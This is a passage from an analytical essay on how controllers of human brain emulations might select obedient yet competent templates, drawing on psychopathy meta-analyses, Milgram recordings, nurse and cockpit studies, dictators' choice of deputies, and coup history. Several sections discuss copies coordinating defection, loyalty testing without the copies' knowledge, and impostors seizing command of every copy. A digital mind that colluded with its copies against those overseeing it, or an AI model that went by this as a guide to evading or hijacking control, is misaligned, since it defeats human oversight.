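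This weakens Hanson's case, because controllers want obedience and docility is only one way to get it. It doesn't support Caplan's prediction of robot-like workers, since a diligent person can have a strong personality, a family and firm opinions about how to do the job. Average job performance is a poor measure of the originality Hanson had in mind, so the most conscientious candidate could be an excellent administrator but a mediocre inventor. The obedience half of the calculation depends on one study of 66 people.

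### People without scruples

Controllers might instead look for someone whom no order would trouble. Such a person need not be docile. Psychopathy is a group of traits that includes lack of empathy, deceitfulness, impulsiveness and little guilt, and ordinary employees have these traits to different degrees. Hedrih (2026) explains in *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance* that psychopathy is usually divided into two kinds. People high in primary psychopathy are cold, fearless, dominant and calculating, while those high in secondary psychopathy are impulsive, hostile and easily upset.

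O'Boyle and colleagues (2012) combined 245 samples, with a total of 43,907 people, to see how psychopathy and two related traits correlate with behaviour at work. The related traits are Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others) and narcissism (an inflated sense of one's own importance). The behaviour studied included counterproductive behaviour, such as theft, sabotage, bullying and unexcused absence. The table gives the average correlations, corrected for imprecise measurement.

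| Trait | Job performance | Counterproductive behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | -0.10 | 0.07 |
| Machiavellianism | -0.07 | 0.25 |
| Narcissism | -0.03 (not significant) | 0.43 |

On these figures, psychopathy lowers job performance only slightly. The most psychopathic of 1,000 employees would perform about a third of a standard deviation below average, so about 63% of people would do the job better. The result is relevant to controllers because 60 of the 146 samples that measured performance or misconduct came from law enforcement and nine from the military.

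Roth and Klehe's newer analysis, *The Enemy Within One's Own Ranks* (2025), found more damage than O'Boyle and colleagues did. It combined 166 samples totalling 49,350 people and concluded that psychopathy substantially reduces task performance and voluntary help to the organisation, and increases counterproductive behaviour. Most of these effects were stronger for secondary psychopathy. The newer analysis probably deserves more weight because it draws on studies published between 2008 and 2024, whereas O'Boyle and colleagues stopped searching in 2011. Much of the earlier evidence on psychopathy also came from a scale of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, on which working people's scores varied less than those of the group used to set its norms. This range restriction may have made the correlations look weaker.

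*Portrait of a workplace deviant*, another meta-analysis, found that psychopathy and Machiavellianism were among the most important predictors of both mistreating colleagues and misconduct against the organisation. The other important predictor was agreeableness for mistreating colleagues and conscientiousness for misconduct against the organisation.

Controllers might reply that they would pick a cold, calm person over an impulsive one. That would remove some of the harm, since primary psychopathy does less damage. O'Boyle and colleagues also found that psychopathy had a weaker link with misconduct in jobs with authority over others, such as police work and management. They warned against concluding that psychopaths in authority are productive workers, and a few more studies could change the result. People with power may also find it easier to hide misconduct.

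This research does not show that such people carry out orders reliably. Stealing from an employer and refusing to shoot a prisoner are both disobedience, but researchers have mostly measured the first kind. In the Belgian scanner study of civilians, scores on a psychopathy questionnaire did not significantly predict who refused to give shocks. Controllers who chose such people would therefore take on a known risk of misconduct without evidence that they would gain obedience.

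Copying could make misconduct harder to control. When one officer in a hundred takes bribes, the other 99 may notice and report it. If all hundred are copies of that officer, they have the same reason to take the money, and each can guess that the others won't report it.

### Choosing for two traits at once

Suppose controllers score 1,000 candidates on obedience and competence, measure both in standard deviations from the average, and choose the person with the highest total. If both traits follow a bell curve and have a correlation of *ρ*, the winner's expected score on each is:

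3.24 × √((1 + *ρ*) / 2)

The total of the two scores has a standard deviation of √(2 + 2*ρ*). The highest of 1,000 totals is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, as it would be for any single measure, and each trait contributes half of that lead.

If the traits are unrelated, the winner scores about 2.29 standard deviations above average on each. About one person in 90 scores that high on a given trait, while about one in 1,700 reaches 3.24. If the traits have a correlation of -0.3, the winner's expected score on each falls to about 1.92, which one person in 36 reaches. If the correlation is 0.3, the expected score rises to about 2.61.

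These scores assume controllers can measure both traits perfectly. The last two columns of the table show what happens if they measure obedience with a test that correlates at 0.34 with the actual tendency to obey, as conscientiousness did in the game-show study. The calculation uses the threshold model from earlier and assumes competence is linked to obedience only through the test score.

| How controllers choose from 1,000 | Obedience test score | Competence | Obeys, if 65% do without selection | Obeys, if 20% do without selection |
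|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedience test only, unrelated to competence | 3.24 | 0 | 94% | 61% |
| Both, correlation 0.3 | 2.61 | 2.61 | 91% | 52% |
| Both, no correlation | 2.29 | 2.29 | 88% | 47% |
| Both, correlation -0.3 | 1.92 | 1.92 | 85% | 42% |

If docility and competence are unrelated, controllers who select for both can get one of the ablest people in the pool. For an order that most people would obey, this lowers the chance that the template obeys by only six percentage points. For an order that only a fifth of people would obey, the chance falls by 14 points, which makes the template slightly more likely to refuse than to obey.

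Controllers can give the two traits different weights. If the traits are unrelated, they can accept an obedience score 10% below the maximum (2.92 instead of 3.24) and get someone 1.41 standard deviations above average in competence, a level that about one person in 13 reaches. The first gains in competence require giving up very little obedience, but each further gain requires giving up more.

A larger pool would help, but controllers would need about 250,000 candidates to find one person who scores 3.24 on both of two unrelated traits. If the traits had a correlation of -0.3, controllers would need more than 25 million.

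Nobody knows how docility correlates with competence. Hanson's remarks on initiative suggest the correlation is negative, while the findings on conscientiousness suggest it is positive. It could also differ between jobs, so that controllers might find plenty of accountants who are both obedient and able but very few such strategists.

### Why dictators choose less able deputies

A ruler may prefer a less able deputy even if ability and loyalty are unrelated traits. The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin explain why in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011). In their model, a dictator appoints a vizier, and enemies plotting against the dictator may offer the vizier a reward for joining them. If the plot fails, the dictator punishes a vizier who joined it, usually with death. The vizier therefore has to judge whether the plotters are strong enough to win.

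A competent vizier is better at judging whether a plot against the dictator will succeed. That makes him useful to the dictator, but it also means he can tell when betrayal is safe. A less competent vizier can't distinguish a promising plot from a hopeless one, so he stays loyal out of caution. Egorov and Sonin conclude that dictators, especially weak and vulnerable ones, give up competence to get this loyalty.

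As an invented example, suppose one plot in five would succeed, and a vizier values the reward for joining a successful plot at 100 and the punishment for joining a failed one at -300. Joining is worthwhile on average only if he is more than 75% sure that the plot will succeed. A vizier whose judgment is right 90% of the time will be correct in only 69% of the cases where he thinks a plot will succeed, so he never joins. One who is right 95% of the time will be correct in 83% of those cases, so he joins, and the dictator is therefore safer from betrayal with the less accurate vizier.

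Controllers of copies could not rely on this effect. A human vizier hesitates partly because he doesn't know who else will join a plot. Copies of one person can make a good guess at what the others will do by asking themselves what they would do, so even a fairly dull copy might realise that the whole army would support it.

Research on real governments supports parts of the theory. In *How the Party Commands the Gun*, Daniel Mattingly studied thousands of Chinese military appointments from 1927 onwards and found that leaders favoured loyal officers when they faced threats at home and competent ones when they faced threats from abroad. This pattern fits leaders who believe they have to choose between loyalty and competence, but it doesn't show that loyal officers are less able by nature.

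*Fighting for Tyranny*, a study of the Red Army in the Second World War by Arturas Rozenas, Roya Talibova and Yuri Zhukov, comes closer to measuring any loss of competence. It compares soldiers from places where Stalin's government had repressed more or fewer people before the war. Those from the more repressed places were more likely to fight to the death and less likely to shirk, but they received fewer medals for personal bravery. The study concludes that repression made soldiers more obedient but reduced their initiative. But commanders decided who got medals, and may have been slower to honour men from districts the government distrusted. The study also concerns people made obedient by fear, who may differ from people who are obedient by temperament.

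Mediocre people may also end up in such jobs even if no one prefers them. In *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations* (2020), Adam Scharpf and Christian Gläßel examined the careers of all 4,287 officers who served in Argentina under the dictatorship and just before it. Officers with poor records, who had little chance of promotion in the regular army, were more likely to join the secret police, where unpleasant work could save their careers. Controllers who advertised for people willing to do anything might attract similar candidates, because people with better prospects would have less reason to apply.

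Evidence from China also suggests that the trade-off can shrink. Ruixue Jia, Masayuki Kudamatsu and David Seim, in *Political Selection in China* (2015), found that good economic results improved provincial leaders' chances of promotion more when they had connections to top politicians. They suggest that a connection makes a junior official loyal, so a senior politician can promote someone able without fear of being overthrown. Testing copies for loyalty might give controllers the same assurance, and the more reliable the test, the less competence they would have to give up.

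### Careless obedience in Milgram's recordings

Milgram counted participants as obedient if they pressed all 30 switches, but the experimenter had asked them to follow a five-step procedure for each question. They had to read it out, judge the answer, announce the voltage, give the shock and read out the correct answer. In *From Legitimate to Illegitimate Violence* (2026), David Kaposi and David Sumeghy checked who followed this procedure, using audio recordings of 136 sessions from four versions of the experiment close to the standard one.

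Petrova (2026) reports in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* that none of the fully obedient participants followed the procedure throughout. On average, they broke it in 48.4% of the sequences that led to a shock, compared with 30.6% for participants who later refused, up to the point where they stopped. Some people left out a step, such as announcing the voltage. Others performed a step in a way that made it useless, most often by reading the next question while the learner was screaming and could not have heard it.

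If obedient people really are more careless, controllers would get copies that carry out orders and botch the details. But the comparison is not quite fair, because obedient participants went through every stage of the experiment, while those who refused left before the end. Violations were rare early on, rose sharply when the learner protested, and stayed high after he fell silent.

The difference in stages could produce the whole gap. Suppose that everyone, obedient or not, broke the procedure in 15% of the first ten sequences and 65% of the remaining twenty. Someone who completed all 30 would have an overall rate of 48.3%, compared with 31.7% for someone who stopped after 15. These invented figures come very close to the real averages, even though they assume that the two groups were equally careful.

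One result is harder to explain this way. Robbins reports in *Milgram's subjects were never aligned* that obedient participants talked over the learner's protests in 28.7% of the sequences where he protested, compared with 9.4% for those who later refused. The obedient group did this more often in every one of those sequences, so the difference remains when people at the same stage are compared. Seven of the participants who refused had made no mistakes before refusing.

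Even this doesn't show that the obedient participants were careless by nature. They may have talked over the screams to avoid listening to them, which would have made it easier to continue. Kaposi and Sumeghy say that one can't tell from the recordings whether people broke the rules out of anxiety, forgetfulness or a deliberate effort to cope. The game-show study is evidence against carelessness, since the people who obeyed more described themselves as more conscientious.

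The experimenter also rarely corrected the violations, although he had told participants at the start to follow the procedure exactly. He had prods for anyone who hesitated to give a shock, but none for anyone who forgot to read out an answer. Participants may have concluded that he cared only about the shocks and acted accordingly. Controllers who punished copies for refusing but ignored sloppy work could likewise end up with careless copies, even if the template had been careful all their life.

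## Whether obedient people fail to stop mistaken orders

Even a skilled and careful copy could do great damage by carrying out an order based on a mistake. Controllers who want copies that never refuse may still want them to report that a target is wrong or a dose is too high. In hospital and cockpit studies, people often fail to stop a superior's mistake, though knowledge, colleagues and training can make a large difference. Some people correct a superior's facts but still carry out his immoral orders, and controllers might be able to select such people. Nobody has measured how common they are.

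### The telephoned overdose

Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes an experiment on 22 hospital nurses working at night, which the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues published in 1966. A researcher calling himself Dr Smith, whom none of the nurses had met, phoned each one and ordered 20 mg of a drug called Astroten for a patient. The label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 mg. Hospital rules did not allow drug orders by phone, and Astroten was not on the ward's stock list. Dr Smith said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the form when he arrived.

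Twenty-one of the 22 nurses went to give the drug, a harmless placebo, before a hidden observer stopped them. When the researchers described the same situation to 33 other nurses and student nurses, 31 said they would refuse.

In interviews afterwards, about half of the 21 nurses said they had not noticed that the dose was too high. The rest had noticed but assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe. A more defiant nurse who had not read the label properly might have given the overdose too, so a lack of courage explains only some of these failures.

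Rank and Jacobson (1977) repeated the experiment with 18 nurses and got a very different result, with only two preparing to give the overdose. In their version, the caller used the name of a real doctor whom the nurses knew of, and the drug was Valium, which was familiar to them. The nurses could also talk to colleagues.

Chance can't explain a gap this large. The results fit a true compliance rate of roughly 77% or more in Hofling's setting and 35% or less in Rank and Jacobson's. But Rank and Jacobson changed three things at once, and nursing may have changed in the decade between the studies. If anything, the familiar doctor's name should have made the order more believable, so I suspect that the familiar drug and the colleagues explain most of the drop in compliance. A nurse who knows what Valium does can recognise a dangerous dose without relying on the label.

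Controllers could therefore reduce mistakes by teaching copies enough to judge their orders. A regime that told its staff as little as possible to preserve secrecy would lose this protection. Consulting colleagues would also help less if the colleagues were copies of the same person with the same blind spot.

Knowledgeable colleagues do not always stop a mistaken order. In *Errors During Resuscitation* (2017), Delaloye, Tobler and colleagues studied 48 hospital teams treating a simulated infant with a dangerously fast heartbeat. Partway through, an actor playing a senior doctor gave an incorrect order. Half of the teams followed it, according to Simply Psychology, and they did so more often when the actor was more domineering.

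### Captains and first officers

An airliner's first officer is supposed to watch for the captain's mistakes. In 1994 the NTSB, the US agency that investigates air accidents, reviewed 37 major accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which the crew's actions played a part. It identified 302 errors, 70 of which were failures to notice or challenge someone else's error. These 70 failures occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents, and first officers made 54 of them.

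The table shows how often investigators recorded that nobody had challenged an error, for the four types that most often went unchallenged.

| Type of error | Errors | Recorded as unchallenged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying the aircraft to the wrong settings | 19 | 13 | 68% |
| Tactical decision, such as continuing a bad approach | 51 | 28 | 55% |
| Handling the aircraft | 46 | 9 | 20% |
| Procedure, such as skipping a checklist | 73 | 11 | 15% |

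The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1994), a letter to the US aviation regulator, suggests why crews let bad decisions pass more often than procedural slips. Nobody can dispute a first officer who points out that the captain has forgotten to switch on the transponder, but saying that the captain should abandon the landing questions his judgment and may seem to question his authority. When the mistake is a failure to act, there is also no clear moment to speak, so the first officer may wait and hope that the captain acts.

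If copies behaved like these crews, controllers might hear about a wrong map reference but not about a disastrous plan.

These figures do not show how many first officers kept quiet out of deference. The investigators could not tell whether someone had missed the error or had seen it and said nothing. They also studied only accidents, so the review leaves out every flight on which a first officer spoke up and prevented an accident.

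The Charlotte crash of 1994 is a clearer case, because it involved an order. The GAO, which audits government programmes for the US Congress, reports that the wind suddenly changed direction and the captain gave the first officer an incorrect order. The first officer did not question it. The crash killed 37 people.

Later research suggests that speaking up is not always enough to prevent an accident. *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) analysed cockpit transcripts from 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018. In all but two of them, someone in the crew mentioned a hazard. In one accident, the flight engineer warned twice that the aircraft was flying too slowly, but the others were looking for a light that marked the way to the runway, and the aircraft stalled and crashed.

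This does not contradict the NTSB's findings, because mentioning a hazard is much easier than challenging a captain. Noort and colleagues counted as speaking up both a co-pilot's remark that there were a lot of birds about and warnings by captains. In the accidents they studied, crews who ignored or dismissed concerns heard fewer of them, so selecting copies who speak up would do little good if those controlling the copies ignored them.

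### What training changed

In 1977 two jumbo jets collided on a runway in Tenerife, killing 583 people, after a Dutch captain began take-off without clearance. *The Tenerife moment in health professions’ education* describes a first officer who doubted the clearance and a flight engineer who raised a question and then backed down. Airlines responded with training now called crew resource management, which grew out of a NASA-sponsored workshop in 1979, according to *Crew resource management in the ICU*. It teaches crews to state concerns assertively and to hold their position until someone convinces them they are wrong.

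After about 1981, when airlines began to introduce the training, crews in the accident transcripts responded better to warnings but gave fewer of them. Both changes appeared mainly at airlines from countries where people are less willing to accept inequalities of power. Perhaps crews repeated warnings less because they listened the first time. If the training prevented some accidents, the best-trained crews would also be missing from the data.

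An experiment in medicine gives more direct evidence. Friedman, Perelman and McLuckie (2017), in *Challenging authority during an emergency*, found that trainee anaesthetists who had learned specific ways to challenge a supervisor did better in a simulated emergency than those who had received only general teamwork training. Controllers might therefore be able to teach a compliant copy to report mistakes, instead of finding a template who already did so. The controllers would have to respond well to the reports, unlike the US Air Force, which removed Harold Hering from missile training for asking about launch orders.

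### Who speaks up at work

Organisational psychologists call it "voice" when employees raise problems or suggest improvements. *Voice, Creativity, and Big Five Personality Traits* (Zare and Flinchbaugh, 2019) combined earlier studies and found that people high in openness, extraversion and conscientiousness speak up more. In a laboratory study of 276 people, LePine and Van Dyne found that agreeable people cooperated more but spoke up less.

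Conscientious people and agreeable people both gave stronger shocks in the French game-show study. A template chosen for agreeableness would probably go along with mistaken orders as well as harmful ones. One chosen for conscientiousness might obey and still point out mistakes, which is what the controllers want. But psychologists measured obedience and speaking up in different groups of people, so the conscientious people who obey may not be the ones who speak up.

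Docile people look like a worse choice. In Hanson's account, they tend to be more agreeable and lower in openness, and both traits are associated with speaking up less.

Personality is only part of the explanation. *When is silence golden* (2022), which combined 168 samples totaling 63,134 employees, found that employees' silence was also related to how their leaders behaved and how the employees saw their jobs. *The effects of psychological safety and employee voice behavior* cites research showing that flight attendants keep quiet mainly because they fear punishment, think speaking up is useless or worry about damaging relationships. Controllers could address the first two reasons by rewarding accurate warnings and acting on them.

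It is less clear that speaking up makes someone a better employee. People who suggest improvements tend to perform better, but people who warn about problems tend to perform worse. This is weak evidence against warnings, because supervisors often supply the ratings and may mark down someone who brings bad news. The benefit of a warning that prevents an accident is also hard to measure.

### Stanislav Petrov and the false alarm

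On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet command centre near Moscow when the satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. His job was to assess the alarm and report to his superiors. He told them it was false, though he could not prove it.

Petrov later said he had expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles. The system was also new, and ground radar had detected nothing. Soviet investigators eventually blamed the false alarm on sunlight reflecting off clouds.

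His doubts were reasonable even though the computer rated the alarm as highly reliable. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of an American attack on any night was 1 in 100,000, and that the system gave a false alarm on one night in 1,000. About 99% of alarms would then be false. An officer who relied only on the screen would have ignored how unlikely an attack was.

Nobody had ordered Petrov to launch anything, and he had no power to do so, though people often describe him as a man who disobeyed orders and saved the world. He may have departed from the procedure for reporting an alarm, but his duties included judging whether it was real. Someone who would have turned a launch key on command could also have reported the alarm as false.

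Petrov thought his civilian education mattered. He said that his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to give and follow orders, and that someone else on duty might have reported an attack. He may have been right, but nobody can test this. One correct judgment is also weak evidence of good judgment, especially since Petrov later said he had been far from certain.

### Whether conscience and judgment share a root

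Objecting to a mistaken order or an immoral one requires noticing that something is wrong and telling a superior. If both objections come from the same disposition, controllers who screened out people likely to object to immoral orders would also lose people who would catch the controllers' mistakes.

Nurses' accounts give this idea some support. Of 18 Greek nurses interviewed for *Perceptions and experiences of female nurses*, 11 said that the power imbalance with doctors or managers kept them from raising a conscientious objection. *The role of organizational and professional cultures in medication safety* reports that the same imbalance discourages nurses from reporting doctors' medication errors. *Nurses and subordination* draws on interviews with 15 former nurses about aversion therapy, in which hospitals tried to change gay patients' sexuality by making them associate it with something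 unpleasant. Most said their role had been to carry out orders without question, and they had not challenged the treatment's medical reasoning or morality.

Feeling personally responsible may also lead people to make both kinds of objection. Krackow and Blass (1995), in *When Nurses Obey or Defy Inappropriate Physician Orders*, sent questionnaires to 500 nurses about orders they had thought might harm a patient. Nurses who had refused felt more responsible than those who had complied, according to JoVE, a publisher of science videos. The same was true in Caspar's experiments, but in both cases people answered after the event, and some may have been making excuses.

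Fear of a superior can silence both someone who objects on moral grounds and someone who has spotted a wrong number, even if different traits led them to object. That fear silences both doesn't prove that they share a disposition. Removing the fear might therefore lead people who have no moral objection to correct more factual errors.

People can also check orders carefully for selfish reasons. The nurses in *A grounded theory of the implementation of medical orders by clinical nurses* often double-checked doctors' orders because they feared legal trouble and damage to their standing at work. Controllers could create the same fears in copies, but these fears also tended to make the nurses hide their mistakes when they had carried out an order incorrectly.

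There is clearer historical evidence that people can object to orders on factual grounds without objecting on moral ones. Field Marshal Erich von Manstein argued repeatedly with Hitler about strategy on the eastern front, often for retreats that Hitler opposed, until Hitler dismissed him in 1944. Yet in 1941 Manstein had issued an order calling for the destruction of the "Jewish-Bolshevik system", and a British court later convicted him of war crimes. When officers plotting against Hitler approached him, he would not join them.

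Manstein may have agreed with much of what the army did in the east, so he is not a clear example of someone who obeyed against his conscience. This might not matter to controllers, since they would have a general who challenged their plans and still carried out their crimes. His dismissal also shows that a ruler has to tolerate such a person's arguments to benefit from them.

### How rare such people might be

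In a simulation by Violato and colleagues, 38 of 59 health students (64%) directly challenged a senior doctor who kept failing to insert a breathing tube. In the first version of Milgram's experiment, 35% of participants refused to continue. The two studies had different participants and tasks, but suppose both rates applied to the same 100 people.

A shared cause would make it less common, but not rare, for people to challenge the doctor's mistake and still obey the harmful order. If challenging the doctor and refusing the order were unrelated, about 42 of the 100 would do this. If the two had a correlation of 0.5, about 35 would. Even if everyone who refused the order also challenged the doctor, 29 would.

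Choosing the most obedient of 1,000 candidates without considering how well they caught mistakes would do more damage. Suppose again that challenging mistakes and refusing harmful orders have a correlation of 0.5, and that the controllers' test correlates at 0.34 with obedience and is linked to challenging only through obedience. The chance that the person chosen would challenge the doctor falls from 64% to about 43%. With a perfect test of obedience, it falls to about 7%. Controllers would therefore have a greater need to test for judgment as they got better at measuring obedience.

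Nobody has given the same people both a mistaken order and an immoral one and compared their responses. The correlation between obeying mistaken orders and obeying immoral ones could therefore be anywhere from zero to strongly positive. Controllers with working emulations could run this test on copies, provided the copies did not suspect they were being tested.

Many orders also mix factual and moral questions. Suppose controllers order a strike on a building described as a barracks, and a copy sees from photographs that it is a school. Telling the controllers this is a factual correction. If they reply that they already know and the order stands, the copy has a moral reason to refuse that it would not have had without checking the photographs. Copies that check facts well will discover more such reasons, so controllers would depend more on those copies' willingness to obey despite knowing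 about the harm.

### Impostors and usurpers

Only one of Hofling's 22 nurses questioned who Dr Smith was and why he was on the ward. The others were ready to obey a stranger because he sounded like a doctor. Simply Psychology also describes a 1974 experiment by Bickman in which people obeyed a man in a guard's uniform more readily than one in ordinary clothes, whether or not he was watching them.

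In 1906 a shoemaker named Wilhelm Voigt put on a Prussian captain's uniform he had bought, took command of a group of soldiers he met in the street and led them to the town hall of Köpenick, near Berlin. They arrested the mayor on his orders, and he left with the town's cash. The soldiers obeyed him as the army had trained them to, and the army had no protection against an impostor in uniform.

A usurper could do far more harm than a thief. On 20 July 1944, after a bomb had failed to kill Hitler, the conspirators in Berlin announced that he was dead and used an official emergency plan to order troops to seal off the government district. Major Otto Ernst Remer, a committed Nazi, began to carry out the order. Then the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, put him through to Hitler by telephone. Remer recognised the voice and turned his men against the conspirators, but until then his obedience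 had helped the coup.

A copy would find it much harder to check whether an order came from the ruler, because whoever runs the copy could control everything it sees and hears, including the ruler's voice. An impostor who deceived one copy could probably deceive the rest in the same way and so gain control of an entire army.

Controllers could require every order to include a secret digital key. This would stop an outsider without the key, but a bodyguard or minister who stole it would command every copy at once. The controllers could instead choose a template who is devoted to one ruler and suspicious of everyone else, but such copies might refuse to serve the ruler's chosen successor. A template who asks whether the person giving an order has the right to give it would resist a usurper better, but might also decide that the controllers have no such right.
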